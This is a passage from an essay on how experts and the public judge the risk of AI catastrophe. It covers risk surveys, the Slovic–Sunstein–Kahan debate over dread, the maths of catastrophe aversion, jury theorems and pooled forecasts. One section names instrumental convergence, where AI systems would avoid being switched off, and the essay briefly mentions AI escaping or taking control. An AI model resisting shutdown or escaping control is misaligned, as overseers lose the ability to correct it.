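AI Impacts published the next edition of its survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, gives a median of 10% for the general question about extinction or disempowerment, up from 5% a year earlier. The average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, so a small shift in opinion may again have caused a jump in the median. The gap between the dates for tasks and occupations shrank, but they are still 56 years apart, at 2042 and 2098.

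Experts' answers also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 AI experts, surveyed in three rounds in late 2025, gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if business continued as usual. If the 18 risks were independent, this would mean at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes by 2030. The XPT's AI experts gave a 0.35% chance of a catastrophe by the same year, but the XPT's definition required about 800 million deaths. In the newer study, an outcome could count as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion.

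These inconsistencies are much smaller than the 600,000-fold gap in the XPT's public survey, but AI Impacts did not show its respondents examples of very rare events. Grace and colleagues think such examples might also affect researchers somewhat, although their mathematical training may protect them.

### Experts who don't know the arguments

Someone can know how to build an AI system without having studied how it might cause a catastrophe. Many arguments that AI could escape human control rely on instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people who had taken graduate courses in machine learning or worked in it for at least a year, and 63% said they had never heard of this theory or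 knew only its name. A third said the same about the alignment problem, the problem of making AI pursue the goals that people intend.

The experts who knew least about these ideas were the least concerned. Field found that the experts fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool its users can always switch off and one that expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own. Overall, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated.

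Field's results suggest that some experts dismiss the danger without knowing the case for it. If so, their confidence deserves less weight. But the causation could also run the other way, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. The concepts come from a literature written largely by people who take the risk seriously, so knowing them is partly a sign of belonging to that group. Field's sample of 111 was also small and included only about ten safety researchers, most of whom he reached through a Cambridge fellowship he belonged to.

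Grace and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern. Researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median 9% chance of extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% among those who had thought about it little. Grace and colleagues caution that people may think about the subject more because they are already worried.

A better test would take experts unfamiliar with the arguments, randomly assign some to study the strongest ones on both sides, and measure whether their estimates change. Even that would show only which arguments persuade experts, not whether those arguments are correct.

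### Less risk, more benefit

In Germany, AI experts were less worried than the public. For *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 119 academics to rate the same 71 statements about the next ten years that the German public had rated. People counted as experts if they had more than a year's experience in AI and at least basic knowledge of it. The rating scale ran from −100 to +100.

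| Rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, average of all statements | 25 | 13 |
| Risk, average of all statements | 19 | 35 |
| Benefit, average of all statements | 15 | −5 |
| Likelihood that AI "destroys humanity" | −76 | −20 |
| Risk if AI "destroys humanity" | 31 | 42 |
| Likelihood that humans can no longer control AI | −24 | 18 |
| Risk if humans can no longer control AI | 44 | 57 |

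Experts expected more to happen overall than the public did, but they thought the two catastrophic outcomes were much less likely. They still gave higher risk ratings than the public to criminal misuse, surveillance in public places, and AI that favours certain groups of people.

Brauner and colleagues also estimated how much risk and benefit each affected a person's overall opinion of AI. Benefit counted about twice as much as risk among the public and about three times as much among experts. So besides seeing less risk, experts gave it less weight relative to benefit. That difference in weight is a difference in how people value losses against gains, so it doesn't make the experts' estimates of risk more accurate.

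The two groups may also have faced different risks. Brauner and colleagues asked how risky each development would be "for you personally", and an academic who works on AI has less to fear from it at work than many other people do. Experts gave the statement that AI threatens "my professional future" a risk rating of −13, while the public gave it 15, and both could be right about their own lives. The groups also differed in gender and age. 78% of the experts were men and half were under 37, while the public sample was about half men with a median age of 51. Some of the difference in ratings may have nothing to do with expertise, as with the Dutch study of the millennium bug.

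Brauner and colleagues describe the experts' views as more nuanced because their ratings varied more between statements. I think much of this variation could be noise, because only about 25 experts rated each statement, compared with about 230 members of the public, and averages from small groups vary more by chance. The 11-point difference in risk for "destroys humanity" could easily be due to chance too, though the 56-point difference in likelihood could not.

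Whether AI experts seem more or less worried than the public depends on which experts, which public and which question a researcher chooses, so this study does not show that experts in general worry less. The XPT's experts gave a slightly higher median probability of extinction from AI (3%) than the graduates in the accompanying survey (2%), but the median American in Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey gave 15%.

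### Who answers, and who profits?

Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part in its survey, and 10% in the following edition. A reader who commented on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that unconcerned researchers may not have bothered to open it. With so few responses, the resulting bias could be large. In the newer edition, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. The share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 5%, if no nonrespondent would have given that high a chance, to about 95%, if all of them would have.

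Neither extreme is plausible, and AI Impacts took steps to avoid this bias. The 2023 invitations mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and offered $50. 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than humans, so the survey did not attract mainly people preoccupied with the subject. Grace and colleagues also compared samples of respondents and nonrespondents. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to take part as researchers in general, but industry and academic researchers both gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. The matching medians are reassuring, though they can't rule out differences of opinion between respondents and nonrespondents that are unrelated to where they work.

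Self-selection can strongly affect survey results. Kestin and Soares asked a Harvard audience an adapted version of AI Impacts' general question, and the median answer was roughly ten times the 5% median among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, though the changes to the question may explain part of the gap.

Beliefs about AI can also affect who enters the field. Someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone may refuse to build it, or go into safety research for that reason. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. This could bias estimates of danger in either direction, since optimism about AI's abilities can make both benefits and catastrophes seem closer.

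Financial interests could also lead experts to overstate or understate the risk. An AI developer's employees may own shares that would lose value if governments restricted AI, which gives them a reason to play down the danger. But a company might also gain from frightening claims that make its products sound powerful. Safety researchers depend on funders who think the risk is serious. One such funder, Open Philanthropy, paid for AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

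If money strongly affected experts' judgment, we would expect people in industry to answer differently from everyone else. The equal medians in AI Impacts' survey are evidence against a strong effect, as are LEAP's early results. When the institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists with one another, only 7.8% of the differences were statistically significant, not much more than the 5% expected by chance. But LEAP's forecasts were about AI progress rather than risk. These surveys also include few of the people with the most at stake. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few staff from the leading AI companies because those companies publish less than they used to.

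The heads of these companies forecast much faster progress than LEAP's median expert. They may be talking up their products, or they may know more about their unreleased systems. The FrontierMath result is a reason to take the second explanation seriously.

Some insiders have issued warnings that seem to go against their interests. An Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a similar warning. In IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he denies that such fears are a marketing stunt and claims that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, so resigning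 probably cost him money. This is good evidence that he is sincere, but it has little bearing on whether he is right.

Experts disagree just as widely when they have no obvious stake in an AI company. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts how likely AI is to cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the chance at 60–80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to give a number.

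## Is dread a mistake or a judgment about values?

Even if experts agreed on the chance of an AI catastrophe, the public might still want more protection than the experts recommended. A government would then need to know whether people had the facts wrong or minded some kinds of danger more than others. Through the early 2000s, Paul Slovic, Cass Sunstein and the legal scholar Dan Kahan argued over which of these explains dread.

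### A richer idea of risk, or a wrong count?

Slovic holds that laypeople mean more by "risk" than experts do. They consider whether the people exposed to a danger agreed to it and can control it, who benefits, and how it affects future generations. Suppose rock climbing and a chemical plant each kill 50 people a year. The climbers chose their risk and enjoy it, while the plant's victims are neighbours who get none of its profits. Someone who knows the death tolls are equal can still call the plant riskier because its victims neither chose the danger nor benefit from it. Slovic concluded that experts and the public have "rival rationalities" and should respect each other's.

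Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, a review of Slovic's collected papers, replies that most of the disagreement comes from mistakes about facts, so policy should usually follow the evidence. He begins with the US Environmental Protection Agency's late-1980s comparison of public and expert rankings of health risks. The public's top five concerns included radioactive waste and radiation from nuclear accidents, which the agency's experts did not rank at all. The public ranked indoor radon and indoor air pollution last, but the experts rated both as high risks. Someone who doesn't know that radon causes lung cancer will worry little about it, whatever her values.

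He also doubts that Slovic's ratings reveal people's reasons. The researchers supplied the scales, so respondents did not bring up consent or fairness themselves. A person who wrongly believes that pesticides kill huge numbers of people will probably also rate them as uncontrollable and catastrophic. Some of the rankings are also hard to explain by values. Of 90 hazards, smoking came 9th and marijuana 85th, although people choose to smoke both.

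Sunstein prefers an explanation from the political scientist Howard Margolis, who thinks people often notice a danger without noticing what they would lose by removing it. Parents in New York demanded that schools remove asbestos, even though experts thought the risk was small. When the work closed the schools for weeks, the parents changed their minds. Slovic's own experiments are consistent with this explanation, since people who learn that a technology has large benefits start to think it is less risky, although they have learned nothing about its risks.

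This explanation works better for radon than for nuclear power. The students and League members in *Rating the Risks* ranked nuclear power the riskiest even though they gave low estimates of its yearly deaths. Their fear therefore can't have come from overestimating deaths in an ordinary year, though they may have overestimated how many people a disaster would kill.

The disagreement is also narrower than it appears. Sunstein calls experts "genuinely obtuse" if they look only at the number of lives at stake. He accepts extra protection against dangers that are hard to avoid, cause special suffering or mainly threaten children. He wants policy to include people's values "to the extent that they can survive a process of reflection".

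### What a danger says about a good society

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein recommended that politically insulated experts regulate risk by comparing costs and benefits. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues objected in *Fear of Democracy* (2005) that his account doesn't explain why members of the public disagree so strongly with one another. Mental weaknesses that everyone shares, they argued, would not explain why some people fear guns and others fear gun control.

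The theory of cultural cognition holds that people tend to form beliefs about risk that fit their group and its picture of a good society. It borrows a scheme from anthropology that sorts people by whether they favour hierarchy or equality, and individual or collective solutions. A person who admires business and established authority tends to think industrial pollution is fairly safe, because strict regulation would imply that markets and their leaders had failed. An egalitarian who blames industry for inequality tends to think the same pollution is dangerous. Similarly, one person may hear a warning that AI could cause extinction as an attack on entrepreneurs, while another may hear it as proof of what happens when large companies do as they like.

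If risk beliefs express values in this way, experts who set them aside are setting aside values as well as correcting errors. Kahan and colleagues argue that cost-benefit analysis detaches the law from popular ideas of a good society. They add that this detachment may be the best argument for cost-benefit analysis, since it could keep the law out of a fight over whose way of life to endorse.

In his reply, *Misfearing* (2006), Sunstein argued that cultural cognition is largely a product of limited reasoning, not an alternative to it. He wrote that governments should not neglect people's values, but that ignoring their factual errors is not undemocratic. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that a real commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing popular views as failures of reasoning. But they conceded that they had overstated their case if they seemed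 to want democracies to respect every culturally grounded belief, however wrong.

That concession was necessary, because a belief can express a value and still be false. Reason's *Our Moral Judgments Affect Our Perception of COVID Risk* describes research by Cailin O'Connor and colleagues in which people rated activities they approved of as less likely to spread the virus than similar activities they disapproved of. But a virus spreads as easily at a protest as at an equally crowded party. So tracing the public's dread of AI to its values would not show that the dread is justified.

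### Would better reasoning end the argument?

If Sunstein is right that cultural cognition comes from poor reasoning, people who reason well should agree more. Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues tested this in 2012 by giving about 1,500 US adults questions on science and arithmetic and asking how serious a risk climate change posed. The best scorers were slightly less worried on average. Egalitarians who favoured collective solutions and individualists who favoured hierarchy disagreed more among high scorers than among low scorers. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016) reports the same pattern for fracking and for letting citizens carry concealed handguns.

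A survey like this can't show how the division arose. The best-informed people on each side may read different newspapers and trust different scientists, so their views could diverge even if each person reasoned honestly from what they had read. Kahan and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which people worked out from a table of numbers whether a skin cream helped a rash or made it worse. Numerate people did better. When the same numbers described gun control and crime, numeracy helped far more if the correct answer suited people's politics.

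This second result is less secure. Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 and again found that people favoured answers that suited their politics, but they did not find good evidence that numeracy strengthens this tendency. The safest conclusion is that teaching people mathematics and science won't by itself make them agree about a danger that divides them politically. Most dangers don't divide people this way. In the United States, for example, people who know more science tend to agree more with scientists about artificial sweeteners and mobile phone radiation, whatever their politics.

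AI catastrophe may be moving from the second kind of danger to the first. In YouGov's polls, liberals have become much more worried than conservatives since 2023. If cultural cognition caused the change, we would expect the gap to be widest among the most numerate respondents. Pollsters could check by adding a few arithmetic problems to their surveys.

### A hundred deaths a year, or a small chance of a million

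The catastrophic part of dread is the easiest to examine with numbers. Suppose that one hazard kills exactly 100 people every year, and another has a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of killing a million. The expected loss is the same:

$$1 \times 100 = \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 100 \text{ deaths a year}.$$

Someone who would rather remove the second hazard is averse to catastrophe. We can describe her by letting the badness of $N$ deaths grow faster than $N$, as $N^b$ with $b$ above 1. This is the reverse of scope insensitivity, where the exponent is below 1. A chance $p$ of $N$ deaths then has a weight of $pN^b$, while the certain loss of $pN$ lives has a weight of $(pN)^b$. Dividing one by the other gives

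$$\frac{pN^b}{(pN)^b} = \left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^{b-1}.$$

Acting on this aversion can mean saving fewer lives in expectation. A government that gives the catastrophic hazard 2.5 times the weight of the certain one will value cutting the chance of catastrophe by 40%, which saves 40 lives in expectation, as much as preventing all 100 certain deaths.

| Exponent $b$ | Weight of the possible catastrophe, relative to the certain deaths | Expected lives saved that would count for as much as 100 certain ones |
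|---|---|---|
| 1 (no aversion) | 1 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 2.5 | 40 |
| 1.2 | 6.3 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.01 |

Over a century, even a government with the mildest aversion in the table, an exponent of 1.1, would let 10,000 people die to lower the chance of a disaster from about 1% to 0.6% if it chose to reduce the catastrophic risk.

Some regulators have chosen the bottom row. A Dutch guideline for hazardous plants tolerates an accident that kills at least 10 people once in 100,000 years, but one that kills at least 100 only once in 10 million years, so an accident with ten times the deaths must be 100 times as rare. The guideline was meant for factories. Applied here, the same exponent implies that a government should let 100 people die to save a hundredth of a life in expectation, which few people would accept.

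Part of the extra weight may just come from counting the losses more fully. A million deaths at once would overwhelm hospitals and disrupt food supplies, and more people would die as a result. Those deaths belong in $N$, and anyone who cares about future people would also include the generations lost in an extinction. Only a preference that remains after these losses are counted is aversion to catastrophe as such.

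### Do people really hold this preference?

People rate nuclear power as risky partly because it could cause a catastrophe, but a high rating doesn't show that they would accept more expected deaths to avoid one. Studies that make people face this trade-off have found little evidence that they would.

In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. When the researchers described the results as lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. When they described the same results as deaths, 78% chose a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would, rather than 400 certain deaths. The wording changed whether most students would risk the larger disaster. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same pattern among university faculty and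 physicians. These probabilities are much larger than 1 in 10,000, so the result may not carry over to rare disasters.

Transport safety is a closer comparison. In a 1995 study of safety on the London Underground by Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes, people did not want to pay more to prevent deaths in one large accident than to prevent the same number in separate accidents. But they valued safety on the Underground about 50% more highly than safety on the roads, which the researchers linked to passengers' lack of control and to who was responsible for protecting them. In this study, at least, the concern about control looked more like a real preference than the concern about catastrophe did.

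Wanting to avoid catastrophes can also conflict with wanting to share risks fairly, as the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in 1980. Imagine two workers. Under one plan, the first worker certainly dies and the second is safe. Under another, each has a separate 50% chance of dying. Both plans cost one life on average, and the second seems fairer. But it has a 25% chance of killing both workers and a 25% chance of killing neither. If $D(n)$ is the badness of $n$ deaths, and nothing else matters, a government that prefers the fairer plan must believe that

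$$\tfrac{1}{4}D(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(1) + \tfrac{1}{4}D(2) < D(1), \quad\text{so}\quad D(0) + D(2) < 2D(1).$$

If $D(0)$ is set at zero, two deaths must be less than twice as bad as one, which is the opposite of catastrophe aversion. Tossing a single coin to decide which worker dies would avoid the conflict, because both workers would face the same risk and exactly one would die, but most hazards can't be allocated this way. Someone who objects to a technology as both unfair and potentially catastrophic therefore has to care about more than the number of deaths, and may have to decide which objection matters more to her.

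### A test for telling errors from values

Sunstein's phrase about values that survive reflection suggests a practical test. An interviewer could tell a person the best available facts about a hazard, including its benefits and what people would have to give up to avoid it, and see whether she still wants the extra protection. The interviewer could then offer her the same choice in different words. If she wants the protection both times, her preference is probably a value. If she stops wanting it when she learns the facts, her preference rested on a mistaken belief, as with the parents and the asbestos. If her preference reverses when the wording changes, she had no settled preference for a government to follow.

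Passing the test doesn't make a preference a good one. Someone who was convinced that AI was perfectly safe and still wanted to ban it for safety's sake would have some other reason for disliking AI. She could vote on that reason, but she should not call it a judgment about risk. Experts have to take the test too, because the physicians in Tversky and Kahneman's research reacted to wording much as students did.

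The test is harder to run on AI because nobody can supply the correct probability. Sunstein advises following the evidence, but that settles the question only if the evidence favours one answer, and the XPT's AI experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about the chance of extinction. A voter who believes either group has not made a clear error of fact. Researchers could still ask her what she would want if the chance were 1 in 1,000 and a pause delayed new medicines by five years, then change the numbers. Most polls that found support for a pause mentioned no downside, so we don't know how many supporters would react like the New York parents.

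### Which parts of the dread of AI would survive?

Hardly anyone has agreed to run a risk of extinction from AI. Sunstein doubts that "involuntary" marks a clear category of risk, because people can buy food grown without pesticides or move somewhere with cleaner air. He thinks the important questions are whether people know about a danger and how hard it would be for them to avoid it. By that standard, extinction is as involuntary as a risk can be, because no one could escape it, even by never using a chatbot and moving to a remote island.

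This objection should still hold after any correction of the facts, but we can't tell from it how much weight consent deserves. Starr inferred in 1969 that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones. When the Environmental Protection Agency analysed arsenic in drinking water, it tested the effect of raising the monetary value of the risk by 7% because people could not choose or control their exposure. Weighting an involuntary risk 1,000 times as heavily could justify halting AI development over a minuscule risk, while adding 7% would rarely change a decision.

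The fear that AI is uncontrollable rests partly on a factual claim, that engineers can't keep advanced systems under control. If engineers could prove that they can, this fear should fade. If they can't control these systems, the estimated probability of catastrophe should already be higher, and a voter who adds further concern is counting the same failure twice. But people may also want humans to govern themselves, even if machines would govern well. That would explain why many people would still see it as a disaster if an AI took permanent control and treated everyone kindly. Brauner and colleagues' question didn't distinguish whether the Germans who made human control their top aim for AI governance wanted it as a means to safety or for its own sake.

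The catastrophic part of dread holds up worst to changes in wording if it means a special horror of many deaths at once. It holds up better if it means concern about losing humanity's future. In Schubert and colleagues' study, people reminded of the long term were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. So a government that discounted the public's concern as exaggerated could be correcting it in the wrong direction.

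Extinction would kill everyone alike, so the unfairness of AI risk lies in who gets the benefits and who makes the decisions. A few companies may earn enormous profits from a risk that they impose on people in countries with no influence over them. Part of this complaint depends on facts. If AI produced cheap cures for common diseases, the benefits would be spread much more widely, and someone who had considered only the companies' profits should then object less. But those cures would do nothing for the future generations that extinction would prevent from existing, and Slovic counts the treatment of future generations among the legitimate concerns that experts tend to leave out.

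For some hazards, unfamiliarity is the weakest reason for fear. A microwave oven may seem strange to its first owner even though engineers understand it well, and her unease should disappear once she learns this. But even the people who study advanced AI don't understand it well, so a layperson's sense that the technology is strange matches the state of the science. That sense is a good reason to think any estimate of the risk could be badly wrong.

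Uncertainty of this kind is a better reason to wait than to panic. Compare an old technology, known from long experience to have a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster, with a new one that scientists think is equally likely to be completely safe or to have a 1-in-500 chance. The average risk is the same, so they are equally dangerous to anyone who has to use one today. But suppose a year of testing would reveal which estimate of the new technology's risk is right. Society could then abandon it if it was dangerous and use it without fear if it was safe. Another year would add nothing to what people know about the old one. A voter who wants to delay AI because it is unfamiliar can therefore be reasoning well, provided that somebody uses the delay to find out how dangerous it is.

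## Do many lay judgments together cancel individual errors?

A referendum on AI would combine millions of judgments, so if some voters are too alarmed and others too relaxed, their mistakes might cancel. This hope is central to epistemic democracy, the view that democratic procedures deserve support partly because they tend to reach good decisions. Its defenders rely on two mathematical results, one about counting votes and one about solving problems together.

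### A thousand voters who are right 55% of the time

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the result about votes in 1785. Suppose that a yes-or-no question has a correct answer, that each voter has the same probability $p$ of choosing it, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. For an odd number of voters $n$, the probability that the majority is right is

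$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Condorcet's jury theorem states that if $p$ is above one half, this probability rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty.

| Voters | Majority right, if each voter is right 55% of the time | Majority right, if each voter is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.93% | 0.07% |

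People who are each right slightly more than half the time can therefore form a majority that is almost always right. But if each voter is right only 45% of the time, the majority of a group of 1,001 is wrong more than 99.9% of the time, and asking one voter at random would be much safer.

A large group can make up for its members' lack of skill. A panel of five independent experts who are each right 70% of the time has a correct majority 84% of the time, the same as a group of 101 people who are each right 55% of the time. But adding a few weaker judges to a good panel can make it less accurate. Three experts who are each right 80% of the time have a correct majority 90% of the time, and adding two people who are each right 55% of the time lowers this to 85%. Adding 998 such people instead would raise the figure above 99.9% if their mistakes were independent.

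### Many voters, few sources

*Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) explains that a secret ballot doesn't make votes independent, because voters who never speak to one another can still read the same reports and make the same mistake.

Suppose the evidence available to the public points to the right answer on 70% of questions, and each voter is right 60% of the time on those. On the other 30%, the evidence is misleading, and each voter is right 40% of the time. Overall, a voter is right 54% of the time. A majority of a million such voters would be wrong on nearly all the questions where the evidence is misleading, so it would be right only about 70% of the time. If the votes were independent, the majority would almost never be wrong. Being right 70% of the time is still better than one voter would do, but adding another million voters would not help, because they would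 be interpreting the same evidence.

Combining many judgments may not help people foresee an AI catastrophe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, voters who rarely make mistakes may still be bad at recognizing a truth that seemed very unlikely beforehand. In Jain's poll, 27% of US voters called extinction from AI likely. If extinction really is likely, only 27% of them were right, and polling more people would increase the chance of a wrong majority.

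### What averaging can't remove

Pollsters can also average numerical estimates, which cancels the differences between people's answers but not an overall tendency to guess too high or too low. Suppose an AI system has a 30% chance of failing a safety test, and four people read the same alarming article about it. Two of them estimate 30% and two estimate 70%. Their average is 50%, which is 20 points too high, and it would be just as wrong if a million people answered in the same proportions.

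For an average of $n$ estimates, the expected squared error is

$$E_n = b^2 + \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

The shared bias $b$ is the amount by which people's answers are too high or too low on average across many questions of the same kind. The variance $\sigma^2$ measures how much individual answers vary around that biased level, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two people's remaining errors. A week of unusually alarming or reassuring news, for example, temporarily pushes everyone's answers in the same direction and so raises $\rho$. Only the last term shrinks as more people answer.

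The table gives the typical error, which is the square root of $E_n$, when $\sigma$ is 20 percentage points.

| People averaged | No shared bias, independent errors | Shared bias of 20 points, independent errors | Shared bias of 20 points, correlation of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| 4 | 10 | 22.4 | 24.0 |
| 100 | 2 | 20.1 | 22.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 20.0 | 22.4 |

The central objection to relying on the number of judgments alone is that pooling does not remove an error people share. Psychologists study scope insensitivity and the distortion of small probabilities because so many people share them. The survey that accompanied the XPT shows how large such an error can be. Its two medians for extinction from AI differed 600,000-fold, so whatever the true probability is, at least one of them was off by a factor of at least about 775 (the square root of 600,000). Surveying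 more people would not have brought the two medians together.

Shared biases can offset each other, though. If voters give too little weight to billions of deaths but too much weight to small probabilities, $b$ is the net effect, which could be smaller than either error. Political division can help too. If half the voters overestimate a risk by 20 points and the other half underestimate it by 10, their average is only 5 points too high. But such cancellation depends on luck, and nobody knows whether it happens with judgments about AI.

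The method of pooling also matters for very small probabilities, because nobody can answer below zero, so large overestimates can't be offset by equally large underestimates. Suppose the true risk is 0.1%, and 90 out of 100 people say so, while the other ten have no idea and answer 50%. The average is about 5%, which is about 50 times too high, but the median is exactly right. A few extreme answers have little effect on the median, but it will still be wrong if most people make the same mistake.

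### Does diversity trump ability?

The political theorist Hélène Landemore has a different argument for trusting large groups. In *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (2012), she argues that a democracy's collective intelligence depends more on how differently its members think than on how able each one is. Later, in *The Argument for Democracy*, she described a process in which everyone may join a discussion on equal terms and a majority vote then settles the matter. Including everyone is the safest way to include the right people, since nobody knows in advance whose way of thinking a problem will require.

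Landemore builds on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. An example adapted from *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) illustrates the idea. Suppose there are four drafts of an AI law, from A, the worst, to D, the best. Ann can improve A to B and C to D, but she can't improve B. Bob can only improve B to C. When each works alone, Ann does better on average, but if she starts with A, she gets stuck at B, and so would a thousand copies of her. Ann and Bob together always reach D, because Bob can turn B into C and Ann can then turn C into D.

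Hong and Page concluded that "diversity trumps ability". The mathematician Abigail Thompson replied in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that their theorem is false as stated. Her counterexample has two equally good options, so people can switch between them without improving anything. The theorem holds if no two options are equally good, but she considers that version trivial.

Thompson illustrates Hong and Page's proof with six problem solvers and a die. Fifty rolls choose the first group, which almost certainly includes all six solvers. The second group is the best 50 solvers from 10,000 rolls, almost certainly 50 copies of the single best one. Hong and Page assume that no solver always finds the best option alone, but that whenever one gets stuck, another can make progress. So the group with all six finds the best option, while the copies sometimes fail to. This comparison has little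 to do with choosing between experts and voters, because real experts are not copies of one person.

Romaniega adds that the theorem requires everyone to rank the options the same way and never replace an option with a worse one. Under these conditions, a group that contains every type of solver always agrees on the correct answer, which is hard to reconcile with real politics. He also proves a similar theorem, under assumptions he considers more realistic, in which ability trumps diversity.

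Most replies to Thompson defend a computer simulation that Hong and Page ran alongside the theorem. In it, 6,840 solvers search 2,000 numbered positions for the highest value, each using three step sizes between 1 and 20. Ten solvers chosen at random did better as a group than the ten best. Thompson reproduced this result but attributed it to randomness. She measured the diversity of two solvers by counting the places where their lists of steps differed, and found that groups chosen to maximize this measure did worse than typical random groups.

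The philosopher Daniel Singer answered in 2019 that diversity does explain the result if we measure it properly. Thompson's measure treats a solver with steps 1, 2 and 3 as completely different from one with steps 3, 1 and 2, although they use the same steps. The lists Thompson printed support Singer. Her ten best solvers used only 10 of the 20 possible step sizes between them, while her ten random solvers used 19. The random group could therefore escape from many more dead ends.

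Singer's reply is convincing about the simulation, but it gives little support for putting AI catastrophe to a vote. The solvers can see at once whether a new position has a higher value. Nobody can see which of two AI safety plans leaves the lower risk of extinction, so a group could pass over Bob's improvement or replace a good plan with a worse one. The solvers also build on one another's work, whereas voters in a referendum mark their ballots separately. The argument supports choosing panel members who think differently from one another more than it supports replacing the panel with the electorate.

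### How well do pooled lay forecasts do?

Pooling improves accuracy on questions that researchers can check. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that taking the median of XPT participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts. In a normal distribution, that would move an average forecaster to about the 84th percentile. But the participants were superforecasters and specialists, and the 38 questions concerned events within about three years. If pooling helped educated members of the public just as much, it would raise them only from about the 3rd percentile to the 21st.

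*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) tested pooled lay forecasts directly. The researchers recruited 500 people through Prolific and Facebook advertisements and asked each of them 20 of 200 questions on topics such as elections, conflicts and share prices. Each question received about 49 lay answers, plus about eight from a group of 39 superforecasters.

| Forecast | Brier score (lower is better) |
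|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| Median of the public | 0.121 |
| Median of superforecasters | 0.096 |

The public's median did far better than a constant guess of 50%, achieving about 84% of the superforecasters' improvement over that baseline. Still, having about six times as many people per question did not make up for the difference in skill or effort. The superforecasters had nine days and could discuss the questions with one another, while the public had an hour, so the gap may partly reflect working conditions. The scored forecasts also extended at most 180 days ahead and mostly concerned familiar kinds of events, for which people can look up past figures.

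In 2024 the lay median ranked second, behind only the superforecasters' median. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that the lay median had fallen to 22nd by October 2025 because AI systems had overtaken it.

The public's pooled forecast of when AI would beat superforecasters was too slow. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports the median answers when the Forecasting Research Institute put this question, as measured on ForecastBench, to its LEAP panel: 2033 from the public, 2030 from experts and 2028 from superforecasters. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasts on ForecastBench* concluded in July 2026 that several AI systems had probably drawn level. The panel was asked when AI would win, not draw level, and the comparison relies on superforecasts from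 2024. But the public also expected less progress than experts did in most of LEAP's other comparisons, even though each public forecast pooled the answers of up to 1,400 people.

### When would a large vote beat a small panel?

In the table, a million people share a bias of 20 points and their errors have a correlation of 0.25, so their average is typically off by 22.4 points. If five experts' individual errors vary as much and have the same correlation, but their shared bias is 5 points, their average is typically off by 13.6 points. The crowd does better only if the experts' bias is above about 18.4 points, so having a million people instead of five makes up for less than two points of extra bias.

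A large lay vote could still estimate the risk better than a small panel if the panel had the bigger shared error. That might happen if all five experts worked for one AI company or had learned the same mistaken theory, while voters drew on many different sources. Voters would also have to lean towards the truth on this question and think about it, but they have little incentive to think when one vote in millions hardly ever changes the result. The public's record on AI gives little reason to expect all of this. Experts share some of the public's faults, so their advantage in judging catastrophic risk is likely but unproven.

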